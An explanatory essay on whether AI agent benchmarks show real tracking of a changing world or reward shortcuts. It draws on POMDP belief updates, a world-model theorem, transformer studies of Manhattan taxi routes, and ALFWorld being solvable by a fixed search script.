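# Do Benchmarks Show Whether AI Agents Track a Changing World or Rely on Shortcuts?

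## What agent benchmarks measure and what tracking a changing world means

An AI agent is an AI model, today usually a large language model, together with the software that lets it observe an environment and act in it over many steps. Agents book travel, repair code, operate websites and steer robots. An agent benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks in a simulated or otherwise controlled setting. Its main result is normally the success rate, the share of tasks that the agent passes on one attempt each. A high success rate does not by itself show that the agent notices what is going on around it and adjusts, because an agent can sometimes finish a task without noticing much.

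### The parts of a benchmark

Suppose a user gives an agent the instruction "Move my dentist appointment from Tuesday to Thursday afternoon, and tell me the new time." The environment is a simulated dental practice, a small database of patients, slots and bookings. The environment state is the set of facts that are true in it at a given moment. The agent cannot see the database, but it can take actions by calling four tools, which list the user's appointments, list free slots, book a slot and cancel a booking. Each call returns an observation, a few lines of text. The harness is the software that connects the model to the practice. It passes observations to the model, carries out the actions the model writes and controls how much of the earlier exchange the model sees at the next step. When the agent stops, a grader (a program or another model) determines whether it has passed.

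A careful grader checks the database rather than relying on what the agent says. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists. For the dentist task, a grader might check that there is a booking on Thursday afternoon, that the Tuesday booking is gone and that the agent reported the right time. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of results from 30 agent benchmarks, describes the usual ways of combining such checks. Under "all-pass" scoring, the result is the product r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N, where each check r is 1 or 0, so one failed check fails the task. Other benchmarks set a threshold. The combined score loses information. Under all-pass scoring, a run in which the agent did nothing and a run in which it rebooked correctly but misreported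 the time both score 0.

A benchmark score also depends on more than the model. Krsteski and colleagues define an agent as a model paired with a harness, because the same model can do much better or worse in different software. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, add the environment and the user who delegates the task to this pair. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, likewise treats a benchmark score as the result of the model and harness together. The harness matters a good deal for memory. If it deletes everything but the last two observations, the agent may lose the fact that Tuesday's booking still stands, and a better model would not necessarily help. A harness that lists all appointments afresh before every step would leave the model much less to remember.

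### Hidden state, observation and belief

The dentist's database is hidden and the agent sees only fragments of it. The standard mathematical description of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought from operations research into artificial intelligence. It has these components:

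- S, the set of possible states of the environment, and A, the set of actions
- Ω, the set of possible observations
- T(s, a, s′), the transition function: the probability that the environment ends up in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s
- O(s′, a, o), the observation function: the probability that the agent then receives observation o
- R(s, a), a reward for taking action a in state s, whose place the grader's verdict takes in most agent benchmarks

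"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and not on how the environment got there.

Since the agent does not know s, the best it can do is to keep a probability for every state it might be in. Kaelbling and her co-authors call this distribution the belief state, b. After action a and observation o, the new belief in state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

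The sum applies the transition function to the old belief to predict the next state. The factor O then corrects this prediction by giving more weight to states in which the observation was likely. Dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Their example is a corridor of four squares in which square 3 is the goal and the other three look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; a robot that meets a wall stays put. At the start, the robot is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief is now 0.10 for square 1 and 0.45 each for squares 2 and 4. It moves east again, still does not see the goal, and its belief for square 4 rises to 0.736. The robot has narrowed down its position by combining its moves with the fact that it did not see the goal.

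The same arithmetic applies to the dentist booking. Suppose nine bookings in ten go through, and the booking tool times out after 5% of successful bookings and half of failed ones. The agent tries to book Thursday at three and gets a timeout. The probability that it now holds the slot is 0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 47%. The agent should next list the appointments, which doesn't change the calendar and shows whether the booking went through. Formally, though, Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish between acting to change the world and acting to learn about it, since in general every action does some of both.

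*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately creates this predicament in twelve kinds of task that require the agent to change something, such as a booking. The agent's first attempt returns an ambiguous status. The change took effect in one hidden version of the environment but not in the other, and the reply is the same in both. An agent that doesn't check whether the change took effect risks a duplicate if it repeats the operation in the first version, and leaves the job undone if it moves on in the second. The scorer then inspects the final state.

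Few language-model agents compute a belief explicitly in this way. *NeSyFS* (2026) points out that the classical methods need an accurate transition or observation model, which is hard to get in messy software environments, and that most language-model agents use the interaction history as a stand-in for the state. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that this leaves out the essential component, a summary of the history that contains everything relevant to the present, and that no amount of reasoning over raw text can supply it. The second claim looks too strong, because a complete log contains all the information needed to calculate the belief. Whether the model does the equivalent of that calculation is still an open question.

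In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term "state drift" for cases in which an agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version of a fact even though the updated fact is in the text before the model. Better search through the log would not fix this, because the model already has the updated fact. Here, "state tracking" means the ability to keep an accurate estimate of the environment state as actions and outside events change it. This does not require explicit probabilities, but the agent's behaviour must change when the facts do.

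### Changes of state and changes of rule

Some changes result from the agent's own actions, such as cancelling a booking. An agent with a reasonable grasp of its tools can predict such a change and needs to look again only to confirm it. Other changes happen without the agent, as when another patient takes the three o'clock slot or the receptionist moves the appointment. The transition function covers these too, since it gives the probability of everything that may hold at the next step. But the agent can learn of a particular outside event only through an observation, and what it saw earlier becomes less reliable in the meantime. If every free slot has a 2% chance per minute of going to somebody else, a slot that was free twenty minutes ago is still free with probability 0.98²⁰, about 67%. The listing was correct when the agent read it but has since become stale information. In an environment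 that changes only when the agent acts, nothing goes stale in this way, so an agent that never looks twice does no worse for it.

All of these are state changes, in which the facts change but the rules stay the same. In a rule change, T or O itself changes. For example, the practice might introduce a system in which a new booking lapses unless the patient confirms it within the hour, so the same call to the booking tool now has a different effect. Or the tool might start printing dates with the day before the month, so the same calendar produces a different observation. An agent that missed a state change can correct its mistake by looking at the calendar again. After a rule change, it may keep misreading what it sees, however often it looks, until it revises its expectations about how the environment works.

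Researchers call those expectations a world model, meaning information in the agent that can be used to predict what will follow from an action in a given state. Mathematical results partly answer whether success at tasks implies such a model. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, separates the ability to simulate many steps ahead within a fixed model from the ability to revise the model when its predictions keep failing in ways that replanning cannot fix. Fan and colleagues similarly distinguish retaining current facts from learning how an environment changes. This distinction depends on how one describes the environment. If the state included "which version of the booking system is running", the rule change would become a state change. The practical difference would remain, because no tool reports the version and the agent has to infer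 it from unexpected results.

### Where the idea of a shortcut comes from

A shortcut is a way to pass a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses the term for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned these positions, so it classified new pictures with the same arrangement correctly but could only guess when the shapes appeared elsewhere. It could also have classified the training pictures by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Because all three rules work on pictures with the same arrangement,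 no number of such pictures could have shown which rule the network used.

Geirhos and colleagues also recount an anecdote about laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle colour differences, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the skill when the experimenters controlled for odour. Geirhos and colleagues apply a principle from comparative psychology to machine learning, that researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result equally well. One way to apply this principle is to measure how well a system that plainly lacks the ability performs. For agent benchmarks, that system can be a scripted reference, a simple hand-written program with no understanding of the task.

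An agent's actions change its environment, whereas a network's answers do not change the pictures of stars it is shown. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) analyses a fault that this difference makes possible. Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. The paper describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One network's input shows the road and the dashboard, while the other's has the dashboard blacked out. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the first network has learned to brake when the light is on. That rule is nearly always right in the recordings. On the road, however, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network does not brake for a pedestrian.

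To test the idea, de Haan and his co-authors printed the previous action as a small number on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, a network that could read this number predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than one that could not, but it played worse. They found the same pattern in other researchers' earlier driving experiments in a photorealistic video game. A network with access to the car's past positions matched held-out demonstrations better than one without it, but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. In both cases the extra information made behaviour worse, and accuracy on recorded data did not reveal this. As a remedy, they trained one network to act on any chosen subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by intervention, either consulting the expert or letting the network act on different subsets and comparing the rewards.

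*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) narrowed the diagnosis to the "copycat problem", in which the misleading cue is the imitator's own previous action. Researchers still disagree about whether these failures are best described as confusion of cause and effect or simply as the imitator drifting into situations absent from its training data. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews the dispute and regards the problem as a continuing hazard under either description, since no fix for one instance has been shown to work for another. Language-model agents could develop the same fault because their input is largely a log of their own past actions. An agent trained on successful runs could learn that "cancel" follows "book" without learning to check that the booking went through.

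### Four kinds of shortcut in agent benchmarks

In the dentist task, a shortcut can enter at four places.

The grader may pass an agent that failed the task. If it checks only for a booking on Thursday, an agent that leaves the Tuesday booking in place will pass. If it searches the closing message for the correct time, an agent can pass by listing every afternoon slot. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, use the term outcome validity for the requirement that a positive grade should mean the agent succeeded. Their second requirement, task validity, is that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability being tested. A deliberately impossible task can violate this. If the right outcome is an unchanged database, an agent that does nothing passes, even if it cannot look up a booking or interpret a rule. The remaining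 kinds of shortcut also violate task validity, because the agent may have moved the appointment without using the ability being tested.

The interface may reveal the answer. Suppose the harness sends the agent a menu of currently possible actions with each observation, and "book Thursday 15:00" appears only while the slot is free. The agent can ignore the calendar and read the menu. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, identify a menu of this sort in the household text games of ALFWorld. A success rate cannot show whether the agent learned the state from the observations or from the menu. Cruder leaks include data left over from earlier runs and reference answers stored where the agent can reach them, both of which Zhu and colleagues warn against in their checklist.

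An agent may be able to succeed by memorising the layout. If the first free slot is at three o'clock in every training and test task, the agent can always book three o'clock. The stars and moons are another example, as are search routines that visit places in order of how often the wanted object was there during training. Testing on new tasks doesn't rule out these shortcuts if the new tasks follow the same patterns as the training tasks.

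Lastly, an agent may succeed through prior knowledge alone. A language model's training data includes a great deal about dentists and booking websites, so it can often guess opening hours, the name of a button or the usual order of steps. Geirhos and colleagues mention earlier systems that similarly answered questions about a film without access to it. Shuffling the slots defeats a memorised position, but a guess from general knowledge fails only when the facts of the task are arbitrary or unexpected.

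Whether something counts as a shortcut depends on what the score is meant to show. A useful assistant should use what it knows about dentists, and reading the menu is harmless if the real booking system will also supply one, which Chen and Chen concede is possible. Both become shortcuts when someone cites the score as proof that the agent tracks the state of the calendar.

### Which results would differ?

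A benchmark can show that an agent tracks the world only if agents that do and agents that don't would tend to get different results. If a tracking agent passes a given test with probability p and an agent with a fixed routine passes it with probability q, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of tracking by p/q. When both would pass 95% of the time, the ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence of tracking, however hard the task looks. If the receptionist moves the appointment halfway through the run, and the tracking agent still passes 90% of the time but the fixed-routine agent only 30%, a pass triples the odds. A deliberate change of this kind is called a perturbation.

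With those figures, a failure divides the odds that an agent is tracking by seven, but only because a tracking agent was likely to pass. If the perturbed task is also harder, or a new error message is obscurely worded, p falls and a failure is much weaker evidence. Matched runs help with this problem. The AGIBenchmark of Zhu and colleagues runs each task once with the final information from the start and once with an outdated version followed by an explicit correction. Both runs require the same end result, so they differ in the correction and not in the goal. It also helps to include changes that should make no difference, such as reordering a list, because an agent that reacts to everything is not tracking either. Even then, an agent may ignore a failed booking either because it does not read its observations or because no booking ever failed during its training. Chen and Chen propose to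 separate these explanations by training a control agent on perturbed tasks and testing it again.

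## What success or failure proves about an agent's model: a theorem and a taxi-route experiment

If some tasks were impossible without a world model, success at them would prove that an agent has one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that such tasks exist for an idealised kind of agent and environment. Their conditions are much stricter than those of any ordinary benchmark, and an experiment with taxi routes shows how poorly success and failure can indicate whether an agent has a world model when the conditions do not hold.

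### The theorem

The environment in the proof has finitely many states, and the agent sees the whole state at every step. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. Its goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen" or "in the next step, have the dishwasher running". A goal may also allow alternative sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

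The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability that any agent could achieve. The number δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. With δ = 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 45% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent reaches 50% of the time. Theorem 1 is that the choices of any such agent determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

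|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, written T(s, a, s′) above. The agent's choices therefore contain the information needed to simulate the environment to that accuracy, regardless of how developers built or trained the agent.

In the proof, a researcher recovers P by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. In the dentist example again, a call to the booking tool might go through with probability 0.9. The goal is to return ten times to the same starting position and make the same call each time. The agent's first action commits it to one of two ways to succeed. If it starts by listing the appointments, at most k of the ten calls must go through, and if it starts by listing the free slots, more than k must. The researcher sets this goal for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and needs to see only the first action each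 time. At k = 8, "at most k" has a 26% chance and "more than k" has a 74% chance. At k = 9, the chances are 65% and 35%. An optimal agent therefore switches from listing the free slots to listing the appointments at k = 9, which gives 9/10 as the estimate of P.

In general, the switch comes at the median number of successes, which for N trials differs from N × P by at most one. An imperfect agent may switch early or late, because near the median the two options are almost equally good and choosing the worse one only slightly lowers the chance of reaching the goal. With δ = 0.7, the switch in this example could come anywhere from eight to ten. Each trial takes two sub-goals and the first action takes one more, so N trials need a goal of depth 2N + 1. This is why the bound contains n − 1 and a factor of 2.

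For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.24 at n = 11 (five trials), 0.07 at n = 101 (50 trials) and 0.02 at n = 1001 (500 trials). An agent that handles only goals of depth 11 could therefore behave as if an even chance were anything from 26% to 74%. Long goals can offset much of an agent's unreliability, since even with δ = 0.9 the error is at most 0.07 at n = 1001.

The bound is less useful for rare events. If a free slot has a 2% chance per minute of being taken by someone else, the bound for δ = 0.1 and n = 101 is 0.021, so the agent could treat this as impossible and still be within the bound. Many outside changes that make information stale are rare in this sense.

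Theorem 2 concerns agents whose goals must be satisfied by the very next state. Such an agent can be optimal even if we can infer nothing about P from its choices, because it only needs to have learned which action is best for each goal. For example, it may reliably pick the booking tool as the most likely way to have a booking one step later, and this choice is right whether the tool works nine times in ten or three times in ten. The proof uses the extreme case of an environment where all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

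Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the recovery procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. None met the condition of Theorem 1, because each failed completely at some goals, but the procedure still worked. At a depth setting of 50, the mean error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. These agents, however, chose their actions by planning with an explicit transition model, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that a researcher can recover such a model from an agent's behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about agents trained without one.

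### Hidden states and Brooks's objection

Real agents rarely see the whole state, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to both cases. For randomised agents, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet we can learn nothing from its choices. The bound is also looser, about 0.12 instead of 0.07 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101. For agents that do not randomise, Cifuentes found that much simpler goals are enough. Written out in full, "at most k of ten" is a list of every order in which the calls could succeed or fail. A goal with just two alternatives, such as "the call goes through r times in a row, or fails s times in a row",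 can serve the same purpose.

Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states holds even in an environment where every state looks the same, so that the agent can never tell where it is. Because the goals concern the true state and have no deadline, an agent can do as well as possible by making the right first choice and then moving at random until the required trials have happened. It may reach its goal without receiving any sign that it has. The theorem therefore concerns knowledge of the rules, and an agent can satisfy it without tracking the state at all. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it might not need the true probabilities either. According to Cifuentes, a penalty for slowness could also make the result false, and many agent benchmarks limit the number of steps.

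This distinction between rules and current facts also matters for an old argument against world models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from constantly sensing and acting, without an internal description. The website A History of AI quotes the line that the world "is always exactly up to date". Richens and colleagues believe their theorem removes a main motive for this approach, because an agent that can handle long and varied goals must have learned a model anyway.

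The theorem counters only part of Brooks's argument, though. Its agent sees the complete state at every step, so it already relies on the world for current facts, as Brooks recommended. This is often good practice because it avoids stale information. But looking at the calendar does not show an agent what would happen if it took an action, and it needs to know that to achieve goals that take many steps. Theorem 2 does not contradict Brooks's position for machines whose goals never reach beyond the next step.

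Brooks may not have meant anything stronger. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study that shares its title with his 1991 paper, quotes his later remark that critics often thought he advocated no representation at all. Müller's *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2007) argued that Brooks rejected central control rather than representation, and that his robots contain as much or as little representation as traditional AI. That view is compatible with Theorem 1, which does not specify where in the agent the information sits. Richens and colleagues claim only that an agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

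### Why a benchmark average falls short

The theorem's condition applies to each goal separately, so an average success rate of 90% does not imply a δ of 0.1. An agent that passes nine tasks and has no chance at the tenth averages 90%, but its δ is 1 and the bound is infinite. Because general agents do not perform equally well at everything, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives guarantees for one transition at a time, based on goals that isolate that transition. By this reasoning, success at the right booking tasks could support a claim about the booking tool, but not about cancellations.

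The 20-state experiment suggests that a low average failure rate can be enough in practice. But Richens and colleagues averaged over either-or goals designed to expose the probabilities, and few benchmark tasks expose them. For "move my appointment to Thursday", the best first action is the same whether the booking tool works 90% or 60% of the time. A fixed routine that always takes that action will score well, so its success is almost no evidence about P. Depth is also a problem, because tasks with about ten sub-goals would leave a wide margin of 0.24 even if an agent met every other condition.

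For a changing world, the theorem's most important assumption is that the rules stay fixed. The theorem allows for state changes, which P already covers. But after a rule change the old P is wrong, and the theorem doesn't show whether the agent will notice. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt, which shows that agents that adapt to many altered environments must have learned a causal model. That takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in one environment. Suppose that marking a slot as taken and sending a confirmation email always happen in the same step. P gives the probability that both happen, whichever of them triggers the other. If the practice then turns off the emails, bookings will continue if marking the slot triggered the email, but stop if the email triggered the marking. An agent that could reach every goal under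 the old rules might have no basis for predicting which will happen.

### The taxi models and their missing map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied the street network of Manhattan, a world simple enough to check completely, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next direction. The training data included no map. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on 91 million random walks through the city.

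All three did well on the usual tests. At least 99% of the turns each one predicted were legal, meaning that a street led that way. Between 96% and 99% of their complete routes for new pairs of start and destination were valid, and the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

But legal turns are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and is played until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

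Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a stricter test, called compression. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, a network should allow exactly the same continuations for both. The network trained on random walks passed in half of the cases, and the other two networks passed in 10% and 5%. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes, using a procedure that added a false street only when a route would not otherwise fit. The map from the random-walk network had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional mistakes could explain this, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

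Lastly, Vafa and colleagues forced the networks to take detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the chosen turn with the legal turn the network rated lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. With a 10% chance of a detour at each step, the shortest-route network produced valid routes only 6% of the time. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 93% of the time when the chance was 50%, but only 51% of the time when it was 75%. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map.

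### The map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the networks' internal activity and reached a different conclusion about the network trained on random walks. For each intersection, they averaged this network's activity over many visits and subtracted the overall average. They used the resulting pattern for each intersection to read the taxi's position during new rides, and could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

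The network might not use the taxi's position to choose moves, even if researchers can read that position from its activity. Beckmann and colleagues tested this by editing the activity. They took pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination, but by different moves. While the taxi was at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's pattern from the network's activity and added the other's. If the network uses these patterns, it should then choose the move that is right for the other intersection. It did so in at least one situation for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, and in more than half of the situations for 94.0%. In a set of 200 situations, the network chose that move 93% of the time after the edit, 8% of the time after an edit with a random intersection's pattern, and never without an edit.

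The evidence that the network represents the streets is good but less complete. When the researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection and then a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6% of streets. A separate decoder, tested on intersections left out of its training, found the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time. The network also encodes the direction of the destination in what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. Removing it left more than 99% of moves legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%. Making legal turns and reaching the destination thus depend on different parts of the network.

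A network with such a map still makes illegal moves because its patterns for different intersections overlap. The patterns for about 4,500 intersections lie mostly within 244 of the network's 1,600 internal dimensions. On familiar rides, the pattern for the true position is strong enough to stand out. In unfamiliar conditions, it weakens while the background noise grows, and the pattern for a wrong intersection can dominate. The network may then choose a move that is legal at that intersection but not at the true one. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns, so many of these mix-ups still produce legal moves. This is another reason why the share of legal turns is a poor measure of whether the network has its position right.

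The map-drawing test created such conditions. Its destinations were typically 32 moves from the start, compared with nine in training. The taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had 20 or more to go in 0.1% of positions on rides like those in training and in 5.4% of positions in this test. Those 5.4% accounted for 57.4% of the test's illegal moves. The control by Vafa and colleagues had ruled out randomly scattered errors, but not errors like these, which come from confusing particular intersections under particular conditions.

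Forced detours have a similar effect. A single detour does not noticeably disturb the position signal, but many in a row take the taxi far from its destination along routes that would be very unlikely in training. With a 75% chance of a detour at each step, 25.6% of rides included an illegal move. Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the pattern for the correct position after every move. The share of detour rides that succeeded rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691. This supports their explanation, since the rest of the network could evidently use a clearer position signal. But the researchers supplied the correct position, and more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed.

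They also found that a low compression score does not necessarily mean that the network represents its position incorrectly. In 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that failed the test, the network's activity indicated the same, correct intersection at the end of both routes. The score fell from 0.983 to 0.167 when the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, so the difficulty lay in the long continuations.

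### What the comparison proves

The original conclusion holds up for the two networks trained on shortest routes. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are from Vafa and colleagues, and the other three are from Beckmann and colleagues. The last column shows the share of intersections for which the position edit worked in more than half of the situations.

| Training routes | Valid, no detours | Valid, 10% detours | Successful, 75% detours | Intersections read reliably | Position edit works |
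|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 6% | 0.0% | 12.7% | 14.9% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 96% | 4% | 0.2% | 17.1% | 16.9% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 63.1% | 99.6% | 94.0% |

Vafa and colleagues' own trained decoder gave a figure that does not fit, recovering the taxi's position in 91% of cases even for the shortest-route network. Richens and colleagues warn that, with a trained decoder, it can be unclear whether the model of the world is in the network, in the decoder or in the two together. The position edit is better evidence because it tests what the network does with the information, and its result agrees with the lower figure.

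Without detours, a network with a good internal map and one without it both score 99%, so success on ordinary routes is no evidence of a map. Under heavy detours, the network with the map still fails 37% of the time, so one failed ride reduces the odds that a network has a map by a factor of only about 2.7. A successful ride under those detours is much stronger evidence, because the other two networks almost never complete one. These ratios come from three networks in one city and will not carry over to other agents, but success should be stronger evidence than failure wherever a perturbation is severe enough to defeat even an agent with an accurate model.

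Better behaviour does not always mean a better map either. Beckmann and colleagues examined a narrower network trained on the same random walks, which succeeded on 77.5% of detour rides, compared with 63.1% for the larger network. Its internal map was no more accurate, and it did somewhat worse on the street decoder and the position edit, but it lost its position less often.

The same caution applies to Vafa and colleagues' result with language models. They gave GPT-4 seating puzzles with three people and three seats, and it solved every puzzle that had a single solution. Its compression score was only 0.21, because when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further statements after each set. Vafa and colleagues interpret this as the lack of a coherent world model. Given the taxi result, it could also mean that GPT-4 represented the arrangements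 but did not use them reliably. The scores fit both explanations. The kind of internal evidence that settled the taxi case requires access to a model's activations and a complete record of the true state, which outside testers of commercial agents seldom have.

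## ALFWorld: household text games solved by a fixed search order

Testers who cannot inspect a model's activations can still edit what it reads and see whether its actions change. Chen and Chen did this with ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks played as text games. They also found that a short script with a fixed search order solves all 134 of the benchmark's test games set in unfamiliar rooms, so it is unclear what the trained agents' scores of around 90% show.

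### The games and the scores

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) converted tasks from a three-dimensional household simulator into text games. Each game starts with a list of the receptacles in a room, such as cabinets, drawers and a fridge, and an instruction such as "clean some bowl and put it in cabinet". Other tasks are to put an object somewhere, to heat or cool it first, to put two objects in the same place, or to examine an object under a lamp. The agent writes commands like "go to cabinet 4" or "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4". It learns what a receptacle holds only by going there and, if necessary, opening it. There are 3,553 training games, 140 "seen" test games set in rooms from the training games with the objects rearranged, and 134 "unseen" test games set in new rooms.

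According to *PACE* (2026), an agent can carry one object at a time and gets no credit for a partly finished task. Agents usually have 50 steps. If the game does not accept a command, it replies "Nothing happens." and the attempt still uses a step. Nothing in the room changes unless the agent changes it.

The first agent that Shridhar and colleagues trained solved just over a third of the unseen games. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) reached 90.8% with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They trained it with GiGPO, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. GiGPO runs eight attempts at the same game and compares the different actions the model took in the same situation.

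Scores this high seemed to show that agents act on what they observe, because an agent cleaning a bowl seemingly has to search for it, notice it and keep track of whether it is clean yet. Shridhar and colleagues had also trained an agent that received no observations. It solved no games, and they concluded that memorising sequences of actions was not a feasible strategy. Feng and colleagues found that, late in training, all eight attempts at a game tended to pass through the same states. A fixed routine would also produce this pattern, though they took it as a sign of a coherent and robust policy.

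### A script that checks one fact per stop

Patrol is a script that serves as a reference for the benchmark. Chen and Chen counted how often each kind of object lay in each kind of receptacle in the training games. Patrol visits a room's receptacles in an order based on these counts, opens any that are closed and checks for the object it needs. Once it finds the object, it carries out a fixed series of actions for that type of task.

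In one unseen game with the bowl task, Patrol searches cabinet 6, then cabinet 5, and finds a bowl in cabinet 4. It takes the bowl, cleans it and puts it in a cabinet, finishing in ten steps without ever checking whether an action worked.

Patrol solved all 134 unseen games in an average of 9.7 steps, and 138 of the 140 seen games in an average of 11.4. In one of the two failures, a ladle was on the dining table, which the frequency table ranked behind 27 cabinets. In the other, Patrol was at a drawer in the same location as a desk, so the game rejected the command to go to the desk and Patrol never found the CDs on it.

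The hand-coded expert that comes with ALFWorld solved 90.3% of the unseen games and 83.6% of the seen ones, even with access to hidden facts about the state. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reports similar figures from a separate run, 122 of 134 unseen games and 116 of 140 seen ones. According to that paper, the expert searches in the order of a built-in table of usual locations. The expert is therefore another routine, and not a very good one, so Patrol's lead over it means little. Patrol's perfect score on the unseen games is the important result.

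Chen and Chen say the benchmark can be solved "open-loop", meaning without feedback. This is a slight overstatement, because Patrol has to look for the object at every stop, so its success is compatible with the zero score of the agent that saw nothing. But Patrol does no state tracking beyond following its own list of steps. It can assume that every action worked because the actions in its routine almost always work in the unmodified games.

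The unseen games do not prevent this shortcut, because bowls still tend to be in the same kinds of places as in training, even though the rooms are new. Chen and Chen acknowledge that Patrol's search order works only because object placement is similar across scenes, and that a benchmark with less regular layouts would need a weaker reference.

### The list of allowed actions

At each step, the agents trained by Feng and colleagues receive a prompt containing the task, the last two observations and actions, the current observation and a list of every action the game would now accept. In one printed example, an agent looking for a mug arrives at a dining table. The observation names seven objects, none of them a mug, and the list contains seven "take" actions, one for each object. An agent could therefore learn from the list alone that there is no mug on the table.

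Chen and Chen tested this with a second version of Patrol that ignores observations and looks only for a "take" action for its target. It also solved every unseen game, and 97.1% of the seen ones.

The list of available actions can even help an agent succeed when it is wrong about where things are. In a game that Feng and colleagues reproduce in full, their agent picks up an egg and carries it to the microwave. It then reasons that the egg is still on the countertop, although the record of picking it up is in its prompt. The list includes "heat egg 1 with microwave 1", and the agent notes that this action is available and chooses it, which heats the egg. This is only an illustration, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determines its choice.

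Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) had already warned, in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, that a list of valid actions can reveal the state of a game. If "unlock box" is valid, for example, there must be a locked box. They trained a small network on twelve text adventures, including *Zork I*, and then trained a second one with every observation and action replaced by a meaningless code. The second network could recognise situations it had met before but had no access to the meaning of the text. It averaged 0.25 of the maximum score, while the network trained on the words averaged 0.21. Yao and colleagues recommended making agents write their own actions and testing them on new games. ALFWorld does test agents on new games, where memorised codes would be of little use, but its list of valid actions still reveals the state.

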